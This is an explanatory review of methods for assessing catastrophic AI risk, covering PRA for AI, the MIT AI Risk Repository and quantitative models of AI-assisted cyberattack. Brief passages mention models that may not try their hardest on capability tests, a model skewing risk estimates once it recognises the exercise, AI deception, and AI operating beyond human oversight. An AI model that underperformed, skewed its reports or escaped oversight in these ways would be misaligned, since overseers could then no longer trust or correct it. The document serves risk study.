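# Repeated and Scenario-Based Assessment of Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

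## What a catastrophic risk assessment contains

A catastrophic risk assessment of an AI system is a study of how the system could contribute to very large harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Developers assess their own models, and governments, academics and outside evaluators also write assessments. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most advanced models to assess such risks but leave the method largely open. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best current method. Assessors have to decide, among other things, how often to redo the work as AI changes and whether to report one overall figure or break the risk into parts.

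### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI and separates the hazard (the source of the danger) from the harm (the damage people suffer). For example, an AI model that can find flaws in software is a hazard, and a month without electricity is a harm. A scenario connects the two by describing who or what starts the chain of events, what has to be true beforehand, which steps follow, which safeguards might stop it and how it ends. A risk model is a calculation that puts numbers on those steps.

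Unlike car crashes, AI catastrophes have no past record for assessors to count, so assessors rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists and combining them. They also use test results and any available incident reports. They may measure severity in deaths, money or less precise terms.

A risk assessment also describes the uncertainty in its estimates. An estimate of 1% means something different when the panel's answers ranged from 0.8% to 1.2% than when they ranged from 0.01% to 10%. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale for treating uncertainty by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At the lowest level, the analyst only names the hazard. At higher levels, the analyst works out the worst case, and then gives a single best estimate. At the highest level, the analyst draws a family of risk curves, and the distance between them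 shows how much the experts or data sources disagree. Most of the advantages of using numbers depend on getting beyond the lowest levels. Touzet and colleagues warn that a figure given alone can look more precise than the judgment behind it.

An assessment covers safeguards that make a catastrophe less likely, such as checks on who may use a model, and safeguards that limit the damage afterwards, such as an emergency response plan. Readers can make little use of a risk estimate unless they know whether the assessor assumed these safeguards were working, failing or absent.

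### What a capability test leaves out

Developers routinely test models for dangerous abilities, and most of the risk estimates they publish are reports of the scores. Touzet and colleagues object that a score is an input to a risk model, not the output. Suppose two models get the same score on a test of hacking skill. One is an internal-only model, which its developer has not released and only a few hundred vetted employees can use. The other is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer can neither withdraw it nor enforce safeguards on the copies. Their risks of misuse differ, because misuse also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want and how well their targets are defended.

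Jackson and colleagues add that the tests are unreliable even as measures of ability. One score often mixes several skills, and a test cannot distinguish the leading models once they all score near the maximum. A test can still rule out a scenario for a particular model by showing that the model cannot do a step the scenario depends on. This works only if the model was trying, which assessors can no longer take for granted.

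A score also doesn't specify the baseline it is measured against. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using AI. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, and marginal risk is what it adds to a world that already has other AI systems. As an invented example, suppose a type of attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year without any AI, models already on the market raise this to 3%, and a new model raises it to 3.2%. The new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If it were the only AI in the world, it might raise the chance from 1% to 3.1%, which would make its absolute risk 2.1 points. Both figures are accurate, but a developer and its rivals can each report a small marginal risk for every release while the total risk keeps rising. The no-AI baseline is also getting harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect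 data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Two meanings of "scenario"

A threat scenario is a specific causal path from an AI capability or behaviour to harm. It includes who acts, how and against what. For example, a criminal group might use a model to break into a power company's network. Developers often group related threat scenarios into a threat model and assess them together. A future scenario, by contrast, describes how the world or AI progress might develop, and assessors judge the risks under those conditions.

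*Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes five futures that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In Plateau, progress stalls and AI does useful but narrow jobs. In Big AI, a few companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a frightening incident. In Arms race, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage. In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves and eventually operate beyond human oversight. The web edition, *The future of AI*, gives each future two endings.

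To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors, cut them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into five futures. It considered giving each future a likelihood but decided not to, so the five serve as conditions for risk estimates rather than as estimates themselves. The break-in at the power company, for example, presumably has a quite different probability in Plateau than in Take-off. An assessor who gives a single number has either averaged over the futures or picked one without saying so.

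Scenarios also go out of date. The Centre considered events up to April 2025, and its Plateau scenario has progress flattening out by late 2026, which is not what happened. British officials drew up five AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and had to redo them a year later. The new edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software task leading models could finish about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The new scenarios have no likelihoods either.

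### Ways of dividing a risk

Granularity is how finely an assessor divides a risk. An assessor can divide it by type of harm, since a blackout that costs billions but kills few people is a different outcome from an epidemic. An assessor can also divide it by domain. Jackson and colleagues, for example, cover only cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and part of the loss-of-control problem, in which AI systems act outside human direction.

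Risk also varies with the actor. A model may help a beginner a great deal but add little for a state's hacking unit, which already has the skills. Actors' incentives also matter, though they are easier to overlook. A ransomware gang wants payment, so it has some reason to leave its victims able to pay, while a terrorist group has no such reason. A developer racing a competitor may cut its testing short. Finally, risk depends on the type of model, such as whether it is open-weight, internal-only or available only through a service that the developer can shut off.

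### How large is catastrophic?

Thresholds for catastrophe vary widely. California's SB 53, as paraphrased by Jackson and colleagues, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Centre for Future Generations defines large-scale misuse as causing more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion in economic damage, or a shift of over 3% in an election result. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, refer loosely to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Some forecasters set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or around 800 million people.

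An event that kills a tenth of humanity, and so meets the forecasters' definition of catastrophe, also meets California's threshold of more than 50 deaths. A consistent estimate of the probability of catastrophe must therefore be at least as high under California's definition, and probably much higher. Two reports that both estimate the risk at 1% may disagree widely if they define catastrophe differently.

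### The same total a year later

Suppose an assessor looks at three threat scenarios and comes back to them after a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Threat scenario | Deaths if it happens | Yearly chance, first assessment | Yearly chance, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Release of a pathogen | 1 million | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% |
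| Total | | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Someone who sees only the totals will conclude that nothing changed, so repeating the assessment without a breakdown is of very little use to them. Someone who sees only the first breakdown will put most of the effort into preventing cyberattacks. That is defensible at the time if likelihood is the guide, but a year later the pathogen is the most likely of the three scenarios. Only someone who compares the two columns line by line will see that the chance of losing control has tripled.

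Differences in severity make this worse. When each scenario's probability is multiplied by its death toll, total expected deaths rise from about 1 million to about 3 million, even though the total probability stays the same. The change in risk also depends on the definition of a catastrophe. The risk stays at 1% under the Californian cut-off, which includes all three scenarios, but rises from 0.1% to 0.3% under the 10%-of-humanity cut-off, which includes only loss of control.

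Adding the chances is only approximately right, because more than one of the events could happen in the same year. When the chances are this small, the error is tiny if the events are independent, but a single advance in AI might make all three more likely. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% may also be noise if the experts could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the assessor needs to know what changed in the world before drawing conclusions from it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were similarly worried that very detailed models built on sparse data give a false sense of accuracy.

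### What AI assessment borrowed from reactors

The practice of splitting a disaster into chains of smaller events comes from engineering. In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from the disaster to its possible causes, joining them with AND (all of them must happen) or OR (any one is enough), until reaching components with a known failure rate, such as a pump. An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. If a pipe bursts once in 100 years and each of two backups fails one time in ten, all three failures happen together about once in 10,000 years.

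That calculation assumes the backups fail independently. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), which traces fault trees to Bell Labs' 1962 work for the American missile programme, shows how this assumption can mislead. General Electric put the odds of a reactor's emergency shutdown failing when needed in an ordinary disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. One concern was that a single shared fault could disable every backup at once, and in West Germany a common defect had disabled a reactor's shutdown relays.

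The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale use of both kinds of tree. It took three years and cost $3 million. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more assurance than the data allowed. An outside review praised the method but sharply criticized some of the calculations, and the Commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Small coolant leaks and operator mistakes both played a part, and the study's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study's breakdown of the risk proved more useful than its headline probability.

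In their 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett picked ten techniques from other industries that AI companies could use, though they did not think these would be enough. One is the bow tie, a diagram with the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards on both sides. They suspected that fault and event trees alone would be too simple for AI, where economics and politics interact with the technology. They also wanted companies to assess risks continuously, starting before they train a model.

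These methods fit AI poorly in several ways. A reactor has a blueprint, whereas developers fit an AI model's billions of internal numbers to data and mostly cannot say which part does what. Reactor engineers in the early 1970s had no meltdown statistics, but they had some failure records for components, and even records of that kind are scarce for AI. Unlike pumps, attackers learn from failure, so their odds of success change from one attempt to the next. A model that improves at one stage of an attack has probably also improved at the others, so multiplying the stages' probabilities as if they were independent understates the risk, as it does for backup systems that share a defect.

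Nuclear regulators use probability estimates, but they also require proof that a plant can survive a fixed list of severe accidents, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues want something similar for AI but accept that current models are too opaque to allow it. This leaves AI assessments with only probability estimates, which cover just the scenarios that assessors thought to include. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give something closer to a lower bound on the risk than a best guess.

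## Listing possible catastrophes with the PRA for AI framework

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives assessors a checklist for finding scenarios, in place of the blueprint a reactor engineer would use. Assessors go through a long list of features of an AI system and its surroundings and ask what harm each one could lead to. They then trace the path to that harm and estimate how likely and how bad it would be. Engineers use the term probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for methods like the reactor study's fault and event trees. The adapted version, PRA for AI, comes as a spreadsheet workbook from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

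The framework favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues think "a mediocre answer to the right question" often helps governance more than "an excellent answer to the wrong question".

### The list of aspects

The features, or "aspects", fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools. Domain knowledge covers risky fields, such as the life sciences or critical infrastructure. Affordances are the access and surroundings that let the system act, including its speed, its tools and the way its developer releases it. Impact domains are what can be harmed, namely individuals, society and the biosphere. The categories split into ten groups and about 60 aspects, which split further into clusters of hazards and single hazards. The framework gives only examples at those two lowest levels, so assessors have to add their own.

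For each aspect, the assessor does a "bottleneck analysis", which means raising that aspect to its highest plausible level, holding everything else about the system fixed, and asking which harms become possible. These include harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The procedure has 11 versions. The shallowest cover only the ten groups of aspects, and the deeper ones examine single aspects and how they interact.

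### Tracing a blackout

Suppose a national grid operator uses an AI system to forecast demand and recommend how to route power. (The scenario and its numbers are invented, but power grid failure is one of the framework's own examples.) The assessor has reached the aspect called "world model richness", roughly how well the system predicts what will happen in the world. One hazard of incompetence is that the system models the grid incorrectly in conditions it has rarely encountered.

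The assessor then traces forwards to what could happen next. For example, in a record heatwave the system might recommend a bad routing, the staff accept it, overloaded lines shut down and the outage spreads. The workbook lists 26 "propagation operators", which are ways for a harm to grow or change as it travels. For one of them, correlation, the assessor asks whether neighbouring grids use the same system and would make the same mistake at the same time.

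Tracing backwards, the assessor starts from a long blackout and asks what must have been true for it to happen. One such condition is that the staff could no longer run the grid by hand. The forward trace missed this condition, and keeping the staff in practice is a possible safeguard against it.

The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Say there is a 30% chance that the operator relies on the system this heavily within the year, a 5% chance that it then makes a serious error, a 10% chance that the staff miss the error and a 20% chance that the resulting outage kills about 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives a 0.03% chance of the whole sequence, or about 1 in 3,300.

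### Bands in place of exact numbers

Assessors using the framework give a likelihood band rather than a figure as exact as 0.03%, because Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events to be false precision. There are nine bands, most of them covering a factor of ten, and the blackout falls in the one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with parallel scales for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage. The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths falls in the second level, the blackout with 1,000 deaths falls in the third, and the death of a tenth of humanity falls in the sixth.

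A fixed table turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the blackout gets a 4. The assessor records the path, the assumptions behind each step, the quality of the evidence and how much the answer depends on any one assumption. Here it depends a good deal on how often the staff miss the error. If the heatwave has overstretched them too and they miss it 40% of the time, the chance rises to 0.12%, which is one band higher and raises the risk level to 5.

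When the assessors have finished, the workbook produces a report card with the highest risk level in each of the ten groups and the highest overall. The workbook can also sort the scenarios under six kinds of societal breakdown, such as critical infrastructure failure. The card comes with a grid of all the scenarios by likelihood and severity, and with the full log of reasons. Readers need the grid and the log because the card shows only maximums, so it looks the same whether one scenario or twenty are at level 5.

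The bands also affect which changes a repeated assessment can detect. In the previous section's invented example, the chance of losing control of an AI system tripled in a year. Yet in the framework's tables, the cyberattack, the pathogen and the loss of control score 5, 6 and 8 in both years. This doesn't matter if the tripling was noise, but the report card will show only large changes, or small ones that cross a boundary, and anyone tracking a slower trend would have to look up the underlying estimates in the log.

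Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that organisations repeat the assessment at scheduled intervals and after a major model update, the discovery of a new exploit or a sudden jump in a warning indicator, such as a model's ability to deceive. Each assessment includes a code for the version of the procedure used, so that a later team can compare results produced by the same version.

### Two other ways to divide the field

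*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database built by finding and merging existing lists of AI risks. The March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. Its domain taxonomy groups risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, with 24 subdomains.

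About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures measure how often people have listed each kind of risk, and Slattery and colleagues do not estimate likelihood or severity. The domain taxonomy is also rather coarse for catastrophes. Cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm share a single subdomain, while discrimination and toxic content have three.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes only six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each one along seven dimensions:

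- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure
- whether humans or AI systems cause it
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causal path is linear or full of feedback
- whether the harm reaches third parties
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on one

Each risk also has a short path from hazard to event to consequence, and a historical parallel. For gradual loss of control, the parallel is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares in under half an hour.

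The dimensions are meant to help identify safeguards. For example, intentional harm calls for checks on customers, and feedback-heavy harm calls for methods that analyse the whole system. The dimensions are less useful for telling risks apart. Weapons and cyberattack are classified the same way on six of the seven, although defending against a pathogen has little in common with defending a computer network.

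| | PRA for AI | MIT AI Risk Repository | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Only in the written scenario | Human, AI or other | Human, AI or a combination |
| Intent | Partly, through operators such as "targeted misuse" and "malfunction" | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | Period covered by the estimate; deployment phase | Before or after deployment | No |
| Domain | Yes, for both knowledge and impact | Yes, 24 subdomains | Six chosen risks |
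| Model type | Yes, for the system under assessment | No | No |

None of the three has a field for what the actor wants. The Repository classifies both a ransomware gang and a terrorist group as "human, intentional, post-deployment" and has no place to record why one of them might hold back. An assessor using PRA for AI can write those reasons into the scenario, but nothing in the list of aspects prompts them to.

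### Testing the claim to coverage

Wisakanto and colleagues claim systematic coverage of the hazard space, and they also say that nobody could list every way for AI to cause harm. These claims are compatible if "systematic" means only that someone has looked at every row. Doing so is still useful because it can catch scenarios like the blackout, which involves no attacker and no scheming AI. A team that started with a list of attackers and scheming AIs would probably have missed it. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers 8 of their 24 subdomains, and according to Chin, the capability tests that developers typically run concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control. A checklist of 60 aspects would make those omissions much harder to overlook.

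The other two lists can serve as a rough test of whether the rows are complete. One of the Repository's subdomains is the welfare of AI systems themselves, and PRA for AI has no obvious place for it because its impact domains cover only people, society and the biosphere. Chin's geopolitical risk is a harder case. It comes from countries racing one another to build AI, which may lead to war regardless of what any particular model can do. PRA for AI includes war among its severity examples, but its paths begin from a feature of the system under assessment, and a race between states isn't one. An assessor working backwards from the war might find no aspect of the system that led to it. This looks like a limit of any method that assesses one system at a time.

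The framework also has a weakness in how it covers combinations of aspects. Its designers expect some of the worst risks to come from several aspects acting together, but 60 aspects make 1,770 pairs and more than 34,000 groups of three. For groups of three or more, they recommend working from known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination. Coverage is therefore most systematic for single aspects, where the designers say novel dangers are less likely.

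Assessors also have to choose which paths to follow within each row. They are supposed to start with the most severe, judging by the literature and prominent threat models, but this could easily lead them back to the well-known scenarios the checklist was meant to help them look beyond. There is no general rule for when to stop, a gap that Jackson and colleagues find across the whole field.

The Repository's causal taxonomy has a category for every conceivable risk because each of its three questions accepts "other" as an answer. On the question of who causes the harm, 21% of the risks were classified as "other". A complete taxonomy does not guarantee that assessors will think of the worst risk in each category, and neither does a written log, although the log lets a reviewer see which categories they left empty.

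### Whether two teams would agree

There is little evidence of how well the framework works in practice. Specialists in high-consequence risks reviewed drafts of PRA for AI and liked the two-way tracing and the written record of uncertainty. They also asked for practice exercises to calibrate assessors before an assessment. In their 2025 paper, Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook as an early version in initial user testing and say they plan to publish case studies. They report no completed assessment of a real system. The PRA for AI release schedule lists two early versions from late 2024 and a third, with a more detailed taxonomy, expected in June 2025. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, called the method robust and defensible, but their summary of it gives no results.

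There is no published measurement of how often separate teams choose the same bands. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the estimates "may not be perfectly reproducible", and in their own comparison of assessment methods they give PRA the lowest mark for enforcing objectivity. To address this, they have team members make separate estimates, discuss their reasons where they differ widely, and then revise. The members don't have to agree, and the team records the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

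That rule guards against complacency, but it also means that a larger team will tend to report more risk from the same model, because the highest of six opinions will usually be above the highest of two. A team that writes more scenarios will also tend to report more risk, because the report card keeps only the highest score. If a developer's score rises from one year to the next, a reader would want to know whether the team grew. Overlooked scenarios bias the score downwards, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

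Some disagreement would come from the published tables. Up to the third severity level, and again at the fifth, the damage scale equates each death with $10 million. The fourth level starts at 40,000 deaths but only $40 billion, instead of the $400 billion that this ratio implies. This is probably a misprint, but an assessor who goes by cost would place a $100 billion blackout in the fourth level instead of the third, raising its risk level from 4 to 5. The job-loss scale drops from 12 million people at the fourth level to 15,000 at the fifth. The likelihood scale has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of global catastrophe scores 6 if rounded up and 0 if rounded down. These problems are easy to correct, but it is less clear how anyone would apply the top of the nine-point scale for world models, where level 8 involves "transcendent or alternate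 planes of existence".

The other two schemes have the same gap in their evidence. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code each risk independently, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Chin labels gradual loss of control "variable" for both competency and order in the text, but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. If one author can give the same risk two sets of labels, separate teams choosing among nine likelihood levels and six severity levels will surely differ too. Giving several teams the same system and documents and comparing their logs would show how much they differ, and the workbook's fixed format would make this fairly easy.

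## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattack

PRA for AI uses likelihood bands because its designers distrust exact probabilities for unprecedented events. Two other groups have tried to give exact numbers for a narrower subject, cyberattacks by people who use AI. Such attacks already happen, so there is some evidence of how often they succeed and what they cost.

SaferAI, a research organisation, estimates the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, pick test scores that could signal a shift, ask experts how the factors change with those scores, and combine the answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the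 University of California, Berkeley, addresses how likely it is that AI has pushed a risk past the level society should accept.

### The harm formula

The SaferAI team calculates the risk from one type of attack with a single multiplication:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year, 4% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attacks, eight successes and $16 million of harm a year. Now suppose AI leads ten more groups to carry out attacks, lets every group attack five companies a year and raises the success rate to 9%. The annual harm becomes 60 × 5 × 0.09 × $2 million, or $54 million.

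The number of attempts has grown by a factor of 1.5, from 200 to 300, and the success rate by a factor of 2.25. Together these increases multiply the harm by about 3.4. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls the first increase volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift. A company may need more staff to handle additional attempts, and it needs better defences if the success rate rises.

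The team splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing data. It keeps only the steps whose failure would make the whole attack fail, estimates each one's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and multiplies these chances to get the attack's chance of success. An attack with three such steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, succeeds 4% of the time. Raising each chance by 10 percentage points gives 9%, so fairly modest help at every step more than doubles the success rate.

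An expected harm of $54 million does not show whether a catastrophe is possible. It could come from 27 attacks costing $2 million each, or from a 5.4% chance of one attack costing $1 billion, the financial threshold in California's SB 53. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. They also suspect that asking experts for typical values is a poor way to capture rare, enormous losses.

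### Choosing nine attacks

The team sorts attacks by actor, target and method. For actors it uses the RAND research organisation's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets it groups the sectors that the American and British governments list as critical. The team then drops unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist sabotaging a power grid, and attacks for which it expects AI to make almost no difference. It favours attacks with a historical record.

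| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated harm with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of login details for resale | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Banks and online businesses | Knocking a service offline | Higher |
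| About ten professionals | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading cyber unit | Smaller power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading cyber unit | Large power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

The team doesn't treat the attacker's incentives as a separate dimension because it thinks they follow from the actor and the method. But incentives still affect the results. In both sabotage scenarios, the attacker wants an outage that does harm without provoking full retaliation. The larger outage cuts off about a million customers and costs billions of dollars. None of the nine scenarios covers an attacker who doesn't care about retaliation, who might do far more damage.

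### From test scores to expert estimates

The baseline is a world in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI. The team built it from police and government reports, security companies' data and news coverage, mostly from before criminals took up AI widely, and had one specialist review each scenario. The data are poor because attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet, and figures for failed attacks, which are needed to calculate a success rate, are rare.

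To estimate how AI affects cyberattacks, the researchers needed a measure of AI ability, so they reviewed more than 20 sets of cybersecurity tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers could rank the tasks in both sets by difficulty, which let them ask experts questions of the form "If attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to this one, how likely would this step be to succeed?"

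This design lets an assessor reuse the experts' answers. When a developer releases a new model, the assessor looks up its scores and gets a new risk estimate without consulting the experts again. The difference between the new model's estimate and the one for the best existing model would be a rough measure of marginal risk.

Human experts answered the questions for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team invited 43 specialists, and nine accepted. The scenario has ten factors, each paired with five tasks from the relevant benchmark, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a session led by experienced forecasters and answered again.

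Some of the main disagreements were about people rather than technology, and test scores can't resolve them. Several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because newcomers need money and a reputation to join an established operation. Some also thought that existing groups would avoid launching more attacks for fear of drawing attention. Others expected AI to save so much technical work that the number of attacks would rise anyway.

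The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of the expert's range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08, although one would expect people to give wider ranges when they disagree with the rest of the panel. Another expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

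### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had it answer as each of them. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. Unlike a human panel, the simulated one gained nothing from a second round, so the team ran only one round.

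Both panels assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these estimates, so the gaps compound, and the increase in harm that the humans estimated was in places more than ten times as large. The humans expected more harm even though the "current AI" they were judging was weaker on Cybench. Theirs could solve tasks up to 11 minutes long, while the one the simulated experts judged could solve tasks up to 43 minutes long.

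The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but perhaps only because all five were versions of one model. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. In a later paper by members of both teams, Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because an AI model is estimating how dangerous AI models are. They warn that a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and skew its answers. They still don't rule the method out, because so few people know both AI and the relevant field. A good record of forecasting elections or prices would not establish that AI models can judge a step in a cyberattack.

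### Combining the estimates

The team turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, it uses a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. For quantities, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution rescaled to run between a lowest and a highest value, with an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs $1 million, and the fitted curve runs from $0.5 million to $7.5 million, the average cost is $2 million. The average is twice the most likely value because the curve extends much further above that value than below it.

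A computer combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to estimate the average yearly harm. The results form a distribution, from which an assessor can read the average and see how far apart the low and high estimates lie. The distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm and is narrower than the range of harm that might occur in any particular year.

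### What the nine models estimate

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Overall, it was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. The team had chosen attacks for which it expected AI to help, so the seven-of-nine result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

The method probably explains part of the fall in the other two. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also tended to give narrow, symmetric ranges where the baseline had a long upper tail. In the example above, if a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $1 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average drops from $2 million to $1 million. The estimated harm then halves, even though the expert has not said that a typical attack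 would do less damage. The same effect could also have made the estimated rise in the other scenarios too small.

Phishing by amateurs showed the largest rise. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception. The estimate is therefore based more on the estimators' general knowledge than on the link between benchmark scores and risk that the method is supposed to provide.

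To find the main drivers, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method for dividing a total effect among factors that act together. Because the formula only multiplies the factors, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invented ransomware case, the higher success rate accounts for two-thirds of the rise, the extra attempts per group for 18% and the extra groups for 15%. Across the nine real models, none of the four factors is consistently the largest contributor, and attempts per actor is never the largest. The team reports in its summary that AI helps most with gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though the pattern varies a lot between scenarios.

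These rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the four factors are quantities, which the simulated experts estimated much lower than the humans did. If that holds in all nine scenarios, the models understate the role of extra attackers, extra attempts and greater damage relative to that of a higher success rate. Asking a human panel about another scenario, perhaps phishing, would help test this.

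The team also paired some scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. For power utilities, the number of attackers going after large targets rose relative to the number going after small ones, but successful attacks on large targets grew by less. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, although they think comparisons between scenarios can help set priorities.

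In all nine models, attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so safeguards have no effect. The models also hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the missing tail losses and the simulated experts' caution lower them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Whether the tests are saturated

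The team required tests that were not saturated, meaning that the best models could not yet solve nearly all the tasks, and both tests qualified in 2025. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% that autumn. At that pace, the leading models would have solved nearly all the Cybench tasks during 2026, so the test is very probably saturated by now. METR's measurements of AI models on long software tasks also support this conclusion.

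BountyBench is harder to judge. The best score the team had was 12.5%, from an agent built on OpenAI's o3. That model was already ageing, and the public rankings had no results for newer ones. The team also used a rough method to convert this score into a level of ability. The agent had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

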